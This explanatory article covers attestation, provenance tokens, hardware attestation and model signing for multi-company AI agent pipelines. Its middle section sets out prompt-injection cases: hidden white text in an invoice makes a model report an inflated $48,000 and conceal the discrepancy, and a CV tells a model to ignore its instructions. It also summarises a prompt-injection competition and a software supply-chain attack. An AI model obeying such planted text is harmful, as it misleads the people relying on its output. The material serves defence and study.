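# Attestation chains and provenance tokens for components in composed AI pipelines

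## What the parts of a composed AI pipeline would have to prove

An attestation is a signed statement about the state or properties of software or hardware that another party can check. An attestation chain links several such statements, so that someone who has reason to trust the first can check each of the others in turn. A provenance token is a signed record of where a component or an output came from, often with fingerprints of the earlier records it builds on. Engineers have long used both to check single machines and ordinary software packages. In 2025 and 2026, researchers and standards groups began adapting them to composed AI pipelines, in which several components, often run by different companies, pass work to one another. A component can be a model, a tool server, a data service or an agent, which is a language model inside software that lets it plan, use tools and react to the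 results in a loop.

A firm that runs every part of a system can read all of its logs, but once work crosses into another firm, each has records of only its own side. If something goes wrong, nobody can join the two sets of records to reconstruct what happened. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, calls this a broken attribution chain.

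### An insurer and its five suppliers

Suppose an insurer outsources its claims handling to a pipeline of four AI agents, each run by a different company. Agent A, a planner, receives each claim and divides up the work. It sends the claimant's documents to agent B, a document reader, and the details of the claim to agent C, a fraud scorer. Agent B has no model of its own, so it calls M, a language model hosted by a fifth company, over the internet. Agent D, a report writer, combines the outputs of B and C into a recommendation, and the insurer pays or refuses the claim based on it. The insurer may well have a contract with only one of the five companies.

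This pipeline is hypothetical and goes beyond common practice. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that organisations had many agents but rarely connected them deliberately. Customer-facing systems that did chain agents typically passed a query from one to the next, often with only one active at a time.

The closest real parallel among insurers involves a single company. iTnews' *Suncorp to have AI agents in insurance claims process* describes the Australian insurer's plans to use about five agents in parts of its claims process, including intake and routing, with people reviewing any claim an agent would reject. Suncorp can send traces from all its agents to one monitoring platform because it owns the workflow. The insurer in the example has no such platform, and its five suppliers don't particularly want to share their logs.

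Now suppose that a claimant submits a plumber's invoice for $4,800 and the pipeline recommends paying $48,000. The insurer would want answers to five questions:

1. Who runs each component? A message labelled "document reader" could come from company B, from a subcontractor or from an impostor.
2. Which version is running? Company B may have replaced its software on Tuesday, or the host of M may have swapped in a cheaper model under the same name.
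3. What safety assessment did that version pass, and does the result still stand?
4. Who called whom? Perhaps A never sent this claim to B, and B's output belongs to another job.
5. Which bytes did each component release? If B released "4,800" and D received "48,000", the fault lies somewhere between them.

Outsiders such as regulators also have reason to ask for proof. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* mentions a 12-state US pilot of a tool that helps regulators assess how insurers use AI in claims, underwriting and fraud detection.

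No single signature could settle all five questions, because different parties know the answers. Company B can sign for the text it released. If it signs the claim "we run version 3.2", others still have only its word. Hardware attestation, in which a processor signs a report of the software it loaded, is an attempt to provide stronger evidence. A safety certification has to come from the assessor, who also needs a way to withdraw it. Each company can confirm only its own half of the call from A to B.

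Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, focus on the last two questions, which they take to be the ones an investigator must answer after an incident: which deployer (the company that runs a component and holds its signing key) released these exact bytes, and whether both companies authorised the link between them. They built and tested a prototype whose cryptographic parts, they say, are standard. The same parts recur in nearly every design for composed pipelines.

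### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can be used to identify the file. If company B records the hash of the text it released, the insurer can later hash the text that D received and compare the two.

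The hash function works on bytes, so two records with the same meaning can have different hashes. For example, one program may write a record as {"total":4800,"currency":"AUD"} and another may put the currency first. Both sides therefore need a canonical encoding, a fixed way of writing data as bytes. The prototype by Liu and Yu sorts the fields and strips spare spaces, but they note that this falls short of the full published standard for canonical JSON.

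A hash alone does not identify anyone, since anybody can compute one. A digital signature adds this identification. Company B keeps a private key secret and gives out a matching public key. A signing algorithm computes a signature from the private key and the data. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the key and the data, and nobody can feasibly produce a matching signature without the private key.

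One way for the insurer to confirm that the public key belongs to company B is to check a public-key certificate, which is a signed statement that a certain key belongs to a certain name until a certain date. The issuer's own key may need a certificate too, which creates a chain. Suppose the insurer has accepted the public key of root authority R in advance, making that key its trust anchor. R has signed a certificate for a regional issuer, the regional issuer has signed one for company B, and company B has signed the extracted invoice text. The insurer checks company B's signature on the text, then checks each certificate up to R for a valid signature, current dates and whether its issuer has revoked it.

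Instead of a certificate chain, Liu and Yu's verifier uses a local list of approved companies and their keys, much as a web browser keeps a list of root authorities. For six companies that know one another, this is simpler and probably good enough, but somebody has to control who joins the list. If any company can add itself, the verifier can't tell an impostor from a legitimate supplier. A certificate chain also depends on controlling admission, but there the issuers do it, so the chain is only as reliable as the check each issuer made before signing.

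Put a set of claims and a signature together and the result is a signed token. For company B's reading of the invoice it might look like this:

```
issuer:        company B
component:     document reader, version 3.2
output hash:   SHA-256 of the released text
issued:        7 October 2026, 09:14 UTC
expires:       7 October 2026, 10:14 UTC
nonce:         a 128-bit random number
signature:     made with company B's private key
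```

The nonce, short for "number used once", guards against replay. Without it, someone who copied a valid token at 09:14 could present it again at 09:40 for a different claim, and every check would succeed. The insurer can choose a random number and demand a token containing it, which shows that the signer made the token after the request. Alternatively, the signer can choose the number and the insurer can record every number it has seen. This second method needs storage that survives a restart, and it protects only the party that keeps the record. In the Liu and Yu prototype, a verifier can reject a token it has already accepted, but a second verifier elsewhere would have no record of it.

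### Linking one record to another

A claim produces many records, and separate tokens do not show how those records are connected. The simplest way to link them is a hash chain, in which each record contains the hash of the previous one. Suppose agent B writes one record each for the file it received, the text it extracted, and its summary. If somebody later edits the first record, its hash will no longer match the one stored in the second. The records also need signatures, because without them the editor could recompute all the later hashes.

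Removing records from the end of a chain is harder to notice, because the remaining records still form a valid chain. Liu and Yu address a related problem, incomplete delegation paths, by including a signed depth in each record. The verifier rejects any path whose length does not match that depth.

A Merkle tree lets a company show one record out of many without handing over the rest. Suppose company B processes a batch of four documents for four insurers, with hashes h1 to h4. It hashes h1 and h2 together to get h12, and h3 and h4 together to get h34. Then it hashes h12 and h34 together to get the root, and signs only the root. The insurer that owns document 3 also needs h4 and h12, which are called the inclusion proof. It computes h3 from its own document, combines that with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with the signed root. The proof grows slowly with the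 size of the batch. For 1,048,576 documents, it takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The proof shows that document 3 was in the batch, but it doesn't show whether company B left out some other document.

A chain also cannot represent agent D, which draws on two sources at once. The right structure is a directed acyclic graph, which is a set of nodes joined by arrows in which no path along the arrows leads back to its start. D's record holds the hashes of B's and C's records. Both of those hold the hash of A's instruction, and B's also holds the hash of the record from M. The insurer can start from D's record alone and check every record beneath it.

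The composition graph has no loops if each node stands for one signed record, because a record can only contain hashes of records that already exist. If the nodes were companies, B and M would form a loop, since B calls M and M answers B. The designs of 2026 differ on how to sign the graph's arrows and who should sign them.

### What a valid signature shows

A signature can show origin, integrity and consent. Each has a limit that is easy to overlook.

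Origin means that someone holding company B's key made the signature, so a thief who copies the key can make equally valid signatures. Integrity means that the bytes have not changed since they were signed. If B's software turned 4,800 into 48,000 before signing, the signature is still valid. Liu and Yu give the key to the deployer's software surrounding the language model, and not to the model itself, so that the model cannot fill in its own evidence. They must then assume that this software reports accurately. Reid and colleagues similarly argue that signing an activity record commits a company to its account but does not prove that the recorded action took place.

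Consent is the most important thing to prove between companies. When company B signs a record stating that company A called it, the insurer learns only that B claims this. A thief with B's key could attach the same claim to any instruction from A that he had seen. Only A's signature on that specific link in the chain shows that A agreed to it.

The proofs required of a component do not cover whether it behaves safely, so a tool with a verified identity can still return harmful instructions. In *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of hardware protection for agents, Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) set out security goals that include message authenticity (a message comes from its claimed sender), provenance (which sources and components influenced it) and freshness (it is not a replay). They describe their goals as deliberately narrower than agent safety.

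The standard case is prompt injection. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker doesn't interact with the system directly, but writes something that the system will later read. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the failure as one of authority, in which text from an outside source steers the agent as if that source had a right to give it orders.

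The insurer's $48,000 figure could have come from text hidden in the invoice. The claimant adds a line, in white type on a white page, stating that an assessor has already corrected the total to $48,000, with an instruction to report that figure and mention no discrepancy. Company B's agent passes the page to M, which follows the instruction. B truthfully signs the summary as its own output. D combines it with the fraud score and signs the report. Every certificate leads back to a trust anchor, every hash matches, A did call B, and M is the certified version. The insurer therefore gets correct answers to all five questions but still overpays by $43,200.

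Better signatures would not have helped. David C explains that a language model has no internal boundary between instructions and data and only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far. Databases once had a comparable weakness, which programmers fixed by making the database treat user input as data whatever it contained. He doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix. Forough and colleagues say there is no way to "sign your way out" of such an instruction. They add that attesting every step of a delegation can establish which code ran at each step, but not that the user's original intention was preserved.

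*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. An attempt generally counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models date from 2025 and have since been replaced by newer ones. The paper treats its figures as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because contestants saw the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. However, successes kept rising roughly in step with attempts, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

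Developers still commission tests of this kind. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a prompt-injection arena by Gray Swan, the company behind the competition, among the outside evaluations of its Beam model before release. A certification could include the rate at which such attacks succeeded, but a low rate doesn't guarantee that an attack in the next invoice will fail.

Signed evidence is still useful after an injection has succeeded. The insurer can trace the wrong figure to B's output and the call to M behind it, instead of suspecting all five suppliers, and revoke only what it needs to. The evidence might also limit the damage beforehand. David C passes on a rule of thumb that a model reading text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. To apply that rule across five companies, the insurer would have to know where each figure came from,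 which a provenance record could show. If D's report shows that the amount derives from a document the claimant supplied, the payment system can hold the money until a person has looked at the invoice. A human check on rejected claims alone, such as the one Suncorp described, would not catch an injected approval. The rule can be applied without judging whether the invoice is honest, provided B has recorded the document as the source of the amount.

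## Proving what a machine is running (1999–2025)

Company B's signed claim that it runs version 3.2 is a self-report, in which "the witness is also the suspect" (Sokolov, 2026, *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*).

In 1999, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance to look for a hardware-based way to prove what a machine is running. Its successor, the Trusted Computing Group, maintains the specification for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip now common in PCs and servers. The chip holds signing keys that software outside it cannot read.

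### Measured boot

A computer starts in stages. Its firmware loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel loads everything else. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next program before running it. This hash is the program's measurement. The stage sends the measurement to the TPM, which updates a register by this rule:

new = H(old || measurement)

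H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || means joining two strings end to end. The register starts at zero when the machine powers on. Software cannot set it directly and can only submit another measurement. Each stage also adds an entry to an ordinary log file, because the final register value does not show which programs loaded.

A toy hash function is enough to show the arithmetic. Let each measurement be a two-digit number. Write the old register value in front of it, divide by 97 and keep the remainder. Suppose the company that hosts model M starts a server, and (leaving out the firmware stages) it loads three programs:

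| Program | Measurement | Old value and measurement joined | New register value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 41 | 0041 | 41 |
| Monitoring tool | 27 | 4127 | 53 |
| Model server | 65 | 5365 | 30 |

Company B wants proof of what this server loaded, so B's verifier sends a nonce. The TPM produces a quote, which is a signed statement containing the nonce and the register value, 30. The host sends the quote back with the log. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then replays the log by starting from zero, applying the same rule to 41, 27 and 65, and confirming that the result is 30. Finally, it looks up each measurement in a list of approved programs.

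Suppose instead the host had loaded an altered monitoring tool, with measurement 28. The register would have gone from 41 to 54 to 33. If the host sends an accurate log, the replay succeeds, but the verifier does not find 28 on any list. If the host changes the log entry to 27, the replay gives 30, but the quote contains 33.

The rule also captures order. If the model server had started before the monitoring tool, the register would have gone from 41 to 91 to 9. Adding up the measurements instead would give 133 in either order, so the verifier couldn't tell whether the monitor had started too late to see what the server did first.

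Remainders make a poor hash function because the host of the altered machine could submit one extra measurement of 28 to bring the register from 33 back to 30. This works because 3328 leaves a remainder of 30. The host could then send the unaltered machine's log and pass every check. No such shortcut is known for SHA-256.

Sokolov tried the procedure on a software emulator of a TPM, with one register holding a stand-in for a model's hash. A quote from the unaltered system passed. When he put a different value into the register, the signature was still valid but the register no longer matched the reference. When he replayed the first quote against a new nonce, the verifier rejected it. He presents this only as a feasibility demonstration, since he used no real chip or model file.

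Measured boot has limits even on real hardware. It records what loads but does not block anything, and it does not record what happens afterwards. If a machine boots on Monday and an attacker takes over the model server through a bug on Wednesday, the register still holds Monday's value.

### From the whole machine to one isolated program

A quote over the whole boot covers far more than the one program company B wants to check. B's verifier also needs reference values for the firmware, bootloader, kernel and drivers, and a routine update to any of them changes the result. B must also trust all of that software, because the kernel can read the memory of every program on the machine.

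A trusted execution environment (TEE) narrows this down. It is a processor feature that isolates a program from the machine's operator and can sign a report of what it loaded. Intel's SGX, which reached the market in 2015, isolates a chosen part of an application. The processor hashes that part as it loads and includes the hash in a signed report. The measurement excludes the host's operating system because the operating system can't read or change the isolated memory.

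Intel's later TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, so a company can move an existing service without rewriting it. Forough and colleagues point out that this leaves more software to trust than SGX does. The measurement again includes an operating system, but the guest's rather than the host's. TDX also has registers that software inside the virtual machine can extend by the same rule as a TPM.

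Large language models mostly run on graphics processors (GPUs), so protecting the main processor (CPU) is not enough. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its H100. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that this mode needs a TEE on the host's CPU, and that it encrypts and authenticates the traffic between the two chips. The H100 does not encrypt its own memory or the NVLink connection that joins several GPUs, but its successor, the B100, encrypts both.

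A relying party therefore has to check two sets of evidence, from two manufacturers. For M's server, these would be:

1. A TDX quote, which covers the software in the virtual machine and leads back to Intel.
2. A GPU report. As *EnclaveX* (2026) describes for the H100's generation, the GPU signs its evidence and the requester's nonce, which shows that it is a genuine NVIDIA chip in confidential mode.

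*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, the GPU releases the session keys for the protected link only after this chain of evidence validates. Using the same nonce in both reports would show that both are recent, but not that this GPU is attached to this virtual machine. For that, B relies on the software inside the virtual machine that opens the encrypted session with the GPU. The TDX quote covers this software.

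*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, lists several commercial providers with confidential inference already in production and a preview from Microsoft's Azure. It reports a slowdown from the encrypted link of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and near zero for a 70-billion-parameter one. It also warns that TEEs are designed to resist software attacks, so B still has to ask who could physically access the machine and perhaps forge its evidence.

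Neither report necessarily identifies the model. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, typically load from storage after the virtual machine has started. The evidence covers them only if the measured software hashes them and includes the hash, and Sokolov notes that not every deployment does this. Company B would then need a reliable value to compare with the hash, such as one from a signed model file. Without that comparison, the host could swap in a cheaper model and both reports would still be valid.

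### Who produces, checks and uses the evidence

Each chip maker has its own evidence format. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023) set out a common vocabulary for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. This informational document defines roles and messages but leaves the protocols to others.

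An attester produces evidence about itself. A verifier appraises the evidence and signs an attestation result, which a relying party uses to decide what to do. The verifier also needs an endorsement and a set of reference values. An endorsement is a statement in which someone, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's abilities, for example that a certain signing key exists only inside a genuine chip. Reference values are the measurements to expect from approved software.

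The endorsement also covers the code that runs first in a measured boot. No earlier program can measure that code, which usually sits in read-only memory, so the verifier has to rely on the manufacturer's statement about it.

In the insurance pipeline, M's server is the attester and company B is the relying party. Intel and NVIDIA endorse their chips, and the server's software suppliers provide the reference values. B then decides whether to send the invoice to M. Because the verifier signs the result, B needs to trust only the verifier and doesn't have to learn two chip makers' evidence formats. B must trust the verifier a good deal, though, and Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a cautious relying party could first ask the verifier for evidence about itself.

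The architecture describes two ways for the messages to travel:

- In the passport model, M's server sends its evidence to a verifier, gets back a signed result and shows that result to B. It can show the same result to other customers later, much as a traveller shows one passport at many borders.
- In the background-check model, M's server sends its evidence to B. B forwards it unread to a verifier and receives the result, as an employer might check a job applicant's history with a former employer.

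Birkholz and colleagues don't prefer either model. With a passport, the verifier doesn't have to repeat its work, but every customer must be able to read the same result format, and the result is older each time M uses it. With a background check, B can choose the verifier itself, but each check requires a call to the verifier, and M's evidence passes through B. That evidence could reveal, say, an outdated firmware version that an attacker could exploit. *EnclaveX* uses the background-check model. A system can also combine the two, with B returning the result to M for use elsewhere.

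Some of the vocabulary still lacks a finished standard. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* includes a draft with more detail on endorsements and reference values, which lay outside the working group's charter when it wrote RFC 9334. Sokolov also cites the standard terms for attestation results as drafts.

### Showing that evidence is recent

An old quote has a valid signature, so the verifier needs some way to judge its age. RFC 9334 gives three.

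Synchronised clocks are the simplest way to check that evidence is recent. M's server puts a signed timestamp in its evidence. With a 60-second limit, evidence signed at 09:14:00 passes if the verifier appraises it at 09:14:40. This takes no extra messages, but both sides need clocks they can trust, and the limit has to allow for small differences between them. Many TEEs have no clock of their own and would have to rely on one outside their protection.

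Nonces remove the need for clocks, but they add a round trip, and the verifier has to remember each nonce until the answer comes back. With a passport, the verifier and the relying party may each need to send a nonce, because the evidence and the result were made at different times. A nonce also shows only that the signature is recent, so a server that started on Monday can sign Monday's measurements with a nonce it received on Friday.

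The third method uses epoch identifiers. A distributor sends everyone a new identifier at intervals, perhaps once a minute, and each attester includes the latest one in its evidence. One identifier serves any number of attesters, so a verifier stores only the last few, and only the distributor needs a clock. But everyone depends on the distributor and on the network between them. Someone who can hold back identifiers can keep a verifier using an old one, so that it accepts evidence a server made before a break-in. Authenticating the identifiers prevents forgery, and participants can detect missing or reordered ones, but Birkholz and colleagues say that this does not stop an attacker who only delays them.

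With nonces, the insurer would need a fresh exchange with each of five companies, possibly for every claim. Epoch identifiers would require less communication, but the companies would have to agree on who runs the distributor. With either method, a server's state can change a moment after it signs, so they can only limit how old the signed evidence may be.

### The Entity Attestation Token

Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues (2025), in *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, define a common format for both evidence and results. The IETF published it as RFC 9711, a proposed standard, in April 2025. The token is a signed set of claims, written in either JSON, a widely used text format, or CBOR, a compact binary one. Before signing, a token for M's server might look like this (the example is made up, and the longest strings are cut short):

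```
{
  "eat_nonce": "q7Vd2LxR9sKfT4mB",
  "iat":       1791364440,
  "oemid":     76543,
  "dbgstat":   "disabled-since-boot",
  "swname":    "M model server",
  "swversion": ["7.1"],
  "submods": {
    "guest OS":    {"swname": "Example Linux"},
    "GPU":         ["JWT", "eyJhbGci..."],
    "model files": ["DIGEST", ["SHA-256", "b1Qz8mTe..."]]
  }
}
```

The "iat" field is the time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970, and "oemid" identifies the hardware's manufacturer. The "dbgstat" field means that debugging tools, which could inspect or change the server's memory, have been off since it started.

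The part labelled "submods", for submodules, describes the components of a larger device. The example shows the three forms that a submodule can take.

The guest operating system has no signing key, so its claims sit directly in the token and the outer signature covers them. The GPU can sign its own claims, so they go in a nested token that carries its signature. Lundblade and colleagues explain that the GPU's token must sit inside the outer one because, if the two travelled separately, an attacker could replace a faulty GPU's token with a good one from another machine.

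The entry for the model files is a detached digest, which is the hash of claims that the server sends separately. The verifier hashes those claims and compares the result with the digest. In one of the RFC's examples, a TEE hashes its claims and passes the hash to a small hardware block, which puts it in the main token. Untrusted software can then package the token and claims for sending, because any change to the claims would change their hash.

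A detached digest is close to the hash links that a composed pipeline needs, but it can refer only to a bare set of claims. Another signed token has to be included whole. If the insurer's suppliers represented their pipeline by nesting tokens, agent D's token would contain the tokens of B and C, and each of those would contain a copy of A's. In a composition graph, A's record would appear once, with two arrows leading to it. The format allows new claims, so someone could define one that holds the hash of a signed token, but RFC 9711 doesn't include one.

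Submodules do not inherit claims from the token around them. If the outer token reports that debugging is off, the verifier must not assume the same of the GPU, which has to report its own status. The RFC also defines a claim for formal certifications. A verifier typically adds this claim, which points to a registrar where the reader can fetch the certificate.

The format sets no minimum level of security, so a valid token could come from a hardened chip or from ordinary software with a key on disk. To find out which, the recipient has to know how the vendor built the attester or rely on a verifier that has this information.

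### Owner control and privacy

Trusted computing met resistance from the start. Critics including Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, and Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, warned that it would let software and media companies control what people ran on their own computers. For example, a film service could refuse to serve any computer whose quote revealed an unapproved program.

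Later standards show that the concern was fair. RFC 9711 defines a claim, "oemboot", which means that the manufacturer controls the firmware and operating system and that even a company that owns the device is not allowed to replace them. RFC 9334 includes a use case in which a manufacturer ships a machine-learning model inside a product and uses attestation to stop customers from examining the model.

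In a pipeline that spans several companies, this same property is the reason for using attestation, because M's host owns its server and B wants evidence the host cannot fake. A version of the old objection still applies, because whoever writes the list of reference values decides which suppliers can take part. A small supplier with its own well-made kernel could fail the check only because nobody has listed the kernel.

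The other early objection was about privacy. If a TPM signed every quote with one permanent key, any two websites could compare the quotes they received and recognise the same computer. The first remedy was an authority that issued certificates for temporary keys, but the authority knew which computer had each key and could tell others.

In 2004, Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published direct anonymous attestation, a scheme without this weakness. The chip first proves to an issuer that it is genuine and receives a credential for a secret number that the issuer never sees. When it later signs a quote, it adds a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid credential. The verifier learns only that the quote came from some genuine chip in a large group, and the issuer can't identify the chip either. Compromised chips are hard to exclude, however. In the original scheme, a verifier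 could reject one only after somebody had extracted its secret and made it known.

Lundblade and colleagues describe a simpler protection, in which a device derives a different identifier for each relying party. That may be enough for M's host, which might not want customers to know how many servers it has. The insurer would have little use for full anonymity because it wants to know whom to hold responsible.

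### A device made of parts

RFC 9334 covers some systems with several attesters. It gives the example of a large network router with many slots, each of which produces its own evidence. One main slot, called the lead attester, collects it all, adds evidence about the layout and sends everything to the verifier.

The insurer's pipeline has no obvious lead attester. Agent A plans the work, but company A has no authority over B's machines and may not even know that B uses M. Agent D receives only the outputs of B and C. A router's owner can look up what belongs in each slot, but nobody has a complete list of the components in these five companies' pipeline. Forough and colleagues' survey lists combined attestation for chains of agents as an open problem.

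The token format, defined in RFC 9711, takes the same approach. An "entity" can be a chip, a process or a server, but never a person or an organisation. The hardware and software behind a website may count as an entity, but the company that runs the website does not. The claims the RFC defines can therefore identify M's server, its manufacturer and its software, but none names the company that operates the server.

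Nesting also does not mean that M consented to the link with B. M's signature covers the state of M's server, and perhaps a nonce from B, but not B's call about this invoice.

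## Recording where models and agents came from (2019–2026)

The reference values for M's server come from whoever built its software and whoever trained the model. If an attacker tampers with the build, the tampered version's hash goes onto the approved list and every later check succeeds. Engineers have therefore developed ways to record how a file was made as well as its hash.

### A signed plan for each build

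In 2019, Santiago Torres-Arias of New York University and colleagues published in-toto, a system for checking that software went through every step its owner intended. The owner signs a layout, which lists the steps, the keys that may sign for each one, and rules for the files going in and out. Whoever carries out a step then signs a record, called a link, that lists the hashes of the files they started from (the materials) and the files they produced (the products).

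Company B might use in-toto for its document reader like this, with hashes cut to four characters. The first two columns come from the layout and the last two from the links.

| Step | Who may sign | Materials | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write code | Lead developer | None | Source, 7c1e |
| Build | Build server | Source, 7c1e | Package, 90af |
| Test | Test server | Package, 90af | Report, d3b8 |

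A customer checks the signatures and compares the hashes from one step to the next. If somebody swapped the source code on its way to the build server, the build link would list a material with a different hash, such as b204 instead of 7c1e. If somebody skipped the test, its link would be missing.

Malware on the build server is harder to catch. An infected server could take clean source, add malicious code and record the correct hash of the resulting package. The layout can guard against this by requiring two servers to build the package separately and get the same hash.

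The owner also has to write the layout before the work starts. B can do this for its own software, which goes through the same steps every time. Writing one for the insurer's pipeline would be much harder, because agent A decides how to divide each claim when it arrives.

Newer tools often use only the in-toto statement, a simpler format from the same project. It identifies a file by its hash and attaches a claim, called a predicate. A statement doesn't need a layout, so the recipient has to decide which claims to require.

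### Build levels and short-lived keys

Google proposed SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) in 2021 as a way to grade builds. Enyedi (2026), in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, explains that SLSA provenance is an in-toto attestation that records the builder, the build instructions and settings, and the hashes of the software's dependencies. There are three main levels for builds:

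- At level 1, the producer supplies provenance, which may be unsigned.
- At level 2, a hosted build service runs the build and signs the provenance.
- At level 3, the service also isolates builds, so that one build cannot affect another or reach the signing key.

Someone still has to look after the signing keys. A thief who copies a long-lived key can sign malware with it for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids this by tying each signature to a login:

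1. B's build job gets an identity token from its host, such as GitHub, stating which repository and workflow (automated script) it belongs to.
2. The job creates a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio issues a certificate that is valid for a few minutes.
3. The job signs the provenance, and Rekor, a public append-only log, records the signature.
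4. The job deletes the private key.

The certificate has usually expired by the time a customer checks it, but the log entry shows that B signed while it was still valid. The customer also has to know which identity to expect, because anyone with a suitable account can get a certificate in their own name. There is no old key to steal, but anyone who controls B's login even for a few minutes can sign as B.

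### Receipts for signed statements

A shared log makes it easier to detect when a company shows one signed statement to its customers and a conflicting one to a regulator. Rekor is one such log. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, sets out a design for supply chains of any kind. The design, known as SCITT, became an IETF proposed standard, RFC 9943, in June 2026.

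B sends its signed statement to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against its registration policy, adds it to an append-only ledger and returns a signed receipt. A late draft from the IETF compares this to a notary stamping a document. B can then give customers the statement and the receipt. The receipt shows that B registered the statement, so B can't later deny making it, but the statement may still be false.

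Some of the supporting specifications are unfinished. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page lists the interface for registering statements as in final editing and one receipt format as still under review. The architecture covers only statements with a single issuer, so it suits B's build record better than a record of a call from A to B, which both companies ought to sign.

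### Malicious releases with valid provenance

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript libraries, with valid provenance. SLSA (2026) describes how the attack worked:

1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code from a separate copy of the repository. A badly configured workflow ran the proposed code with the main project's access rights.
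2. That code put altered files in a cache that the release workflow also used.
3. When the release workflow next ran, it loaded the altered files. They read the job's identity token from memory and used it to publish packages.

InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes. The worm then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

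The provenance correctly identified TanStack's repository, its release workflow and GitHub's build service, so it would have exposed a fake package built elsewhere. But it did not show that the attacker's code was running inside the release job. A customer who checked for the right repository and workflow would still have accepted the packages.

Several reports said the packages had level 3 provenance. The SLSA project disputes this, saying that the built-in provenance of npm, the registry that distributed them, reaches only level 2. A level 3 service would have kept the poisoned cache out of the release build and prevented the attacker from reaching the signing identity. The project has an interest in defending its own scheme, but the attack did depend on both weaknesses. Both workflow runs that published malware also ended in failure, a clue outside the provenance that standard SLSA verification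 tools don't check.

Level 3 would not have stopped a later attack that used related malware. According to getcommit.dev, someone took over the GitHub account of an employee at Red Hat, a software company, and added malicious code to two repositories. The attacker then triggered Red Hat's normal pipeline, which built packages from that code, signed them and published them. White Cloud Security's *AsyncAPI CI/CD Compromise* describes a July attack in which an attacker got code into another project's repository, and the project's release pipeline then signed and published malware.

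These cases call for different defences. An independent party who rebuilt TanStack from its public source would probably have got a different package, and the mismatch would have exposed the attack. Rebuilding Red Hat's packages from the malicious code would have produced the same malware, so customers needed evidence about the source, such as whether a second person had reviewed the change. SLSA 1.2 has a separate track for recording this.

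### Inside a model signature

A published language model is usually a folder of files. The weights may fill several of them, and others hold the settings and the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model reads. A signature for M's model might cover a list like this one, known as a manifest (the example is made up):

```
weights-1.safetensors    SHA-256: 4be1...
weights-2.safetensors    SHA-256: a07c...
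tokenizer.json           SHA-256: 19d2...
config.json              SHA-256: e6f0...

signature: made by the model's developer over the whole list
```

If the developer signed each file separately, somebody could combine the weights from one version with the tokenizer from another, and both signatures would still be valid. Signing a list of the files ties them together and avoids packing a very large model into one file just to sign it.

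Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the structure of the signature file. An in-toto statement contains the list of file hashes. An envelope holds the statement and its signature, and an outer bundle adds what the recipient needs to check them, such as a certificate and a log entry. The software, *model-signing 1.1.1*, first checks the signature, then hashes the files again and compares the results with the list. In Red Hat's demonstration, a signed copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 model passes verification but fails after the user deletes its settings file.

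Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the model-signing software. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) then turned the software's file layout into a published format. Signers can use Sigstore, a company's own certificates or a bare key. The format reserves space for extra information, but the developers had not yet added support for it.

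A signed manifest could give B the reference value it lacked for the weights on M's server. But many hosts compress a model to run it more cheaply, which changes every hash. Someone would then have to sign the compressed version too, and B would have to decide whether to trust that signer.

Model signing is past the prototype stage, but it is hard to tell how common it is. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the format, says that NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. The company doesn't say how many models, or what share of them, are signed.

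### Signing an agent's description

An agent card is a file that an agent can use to tell other agents what it is and what it can do. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes how the company added Sigstore signatures to these cards in Rossoctl, its open-source software for managing agents on server clusters.

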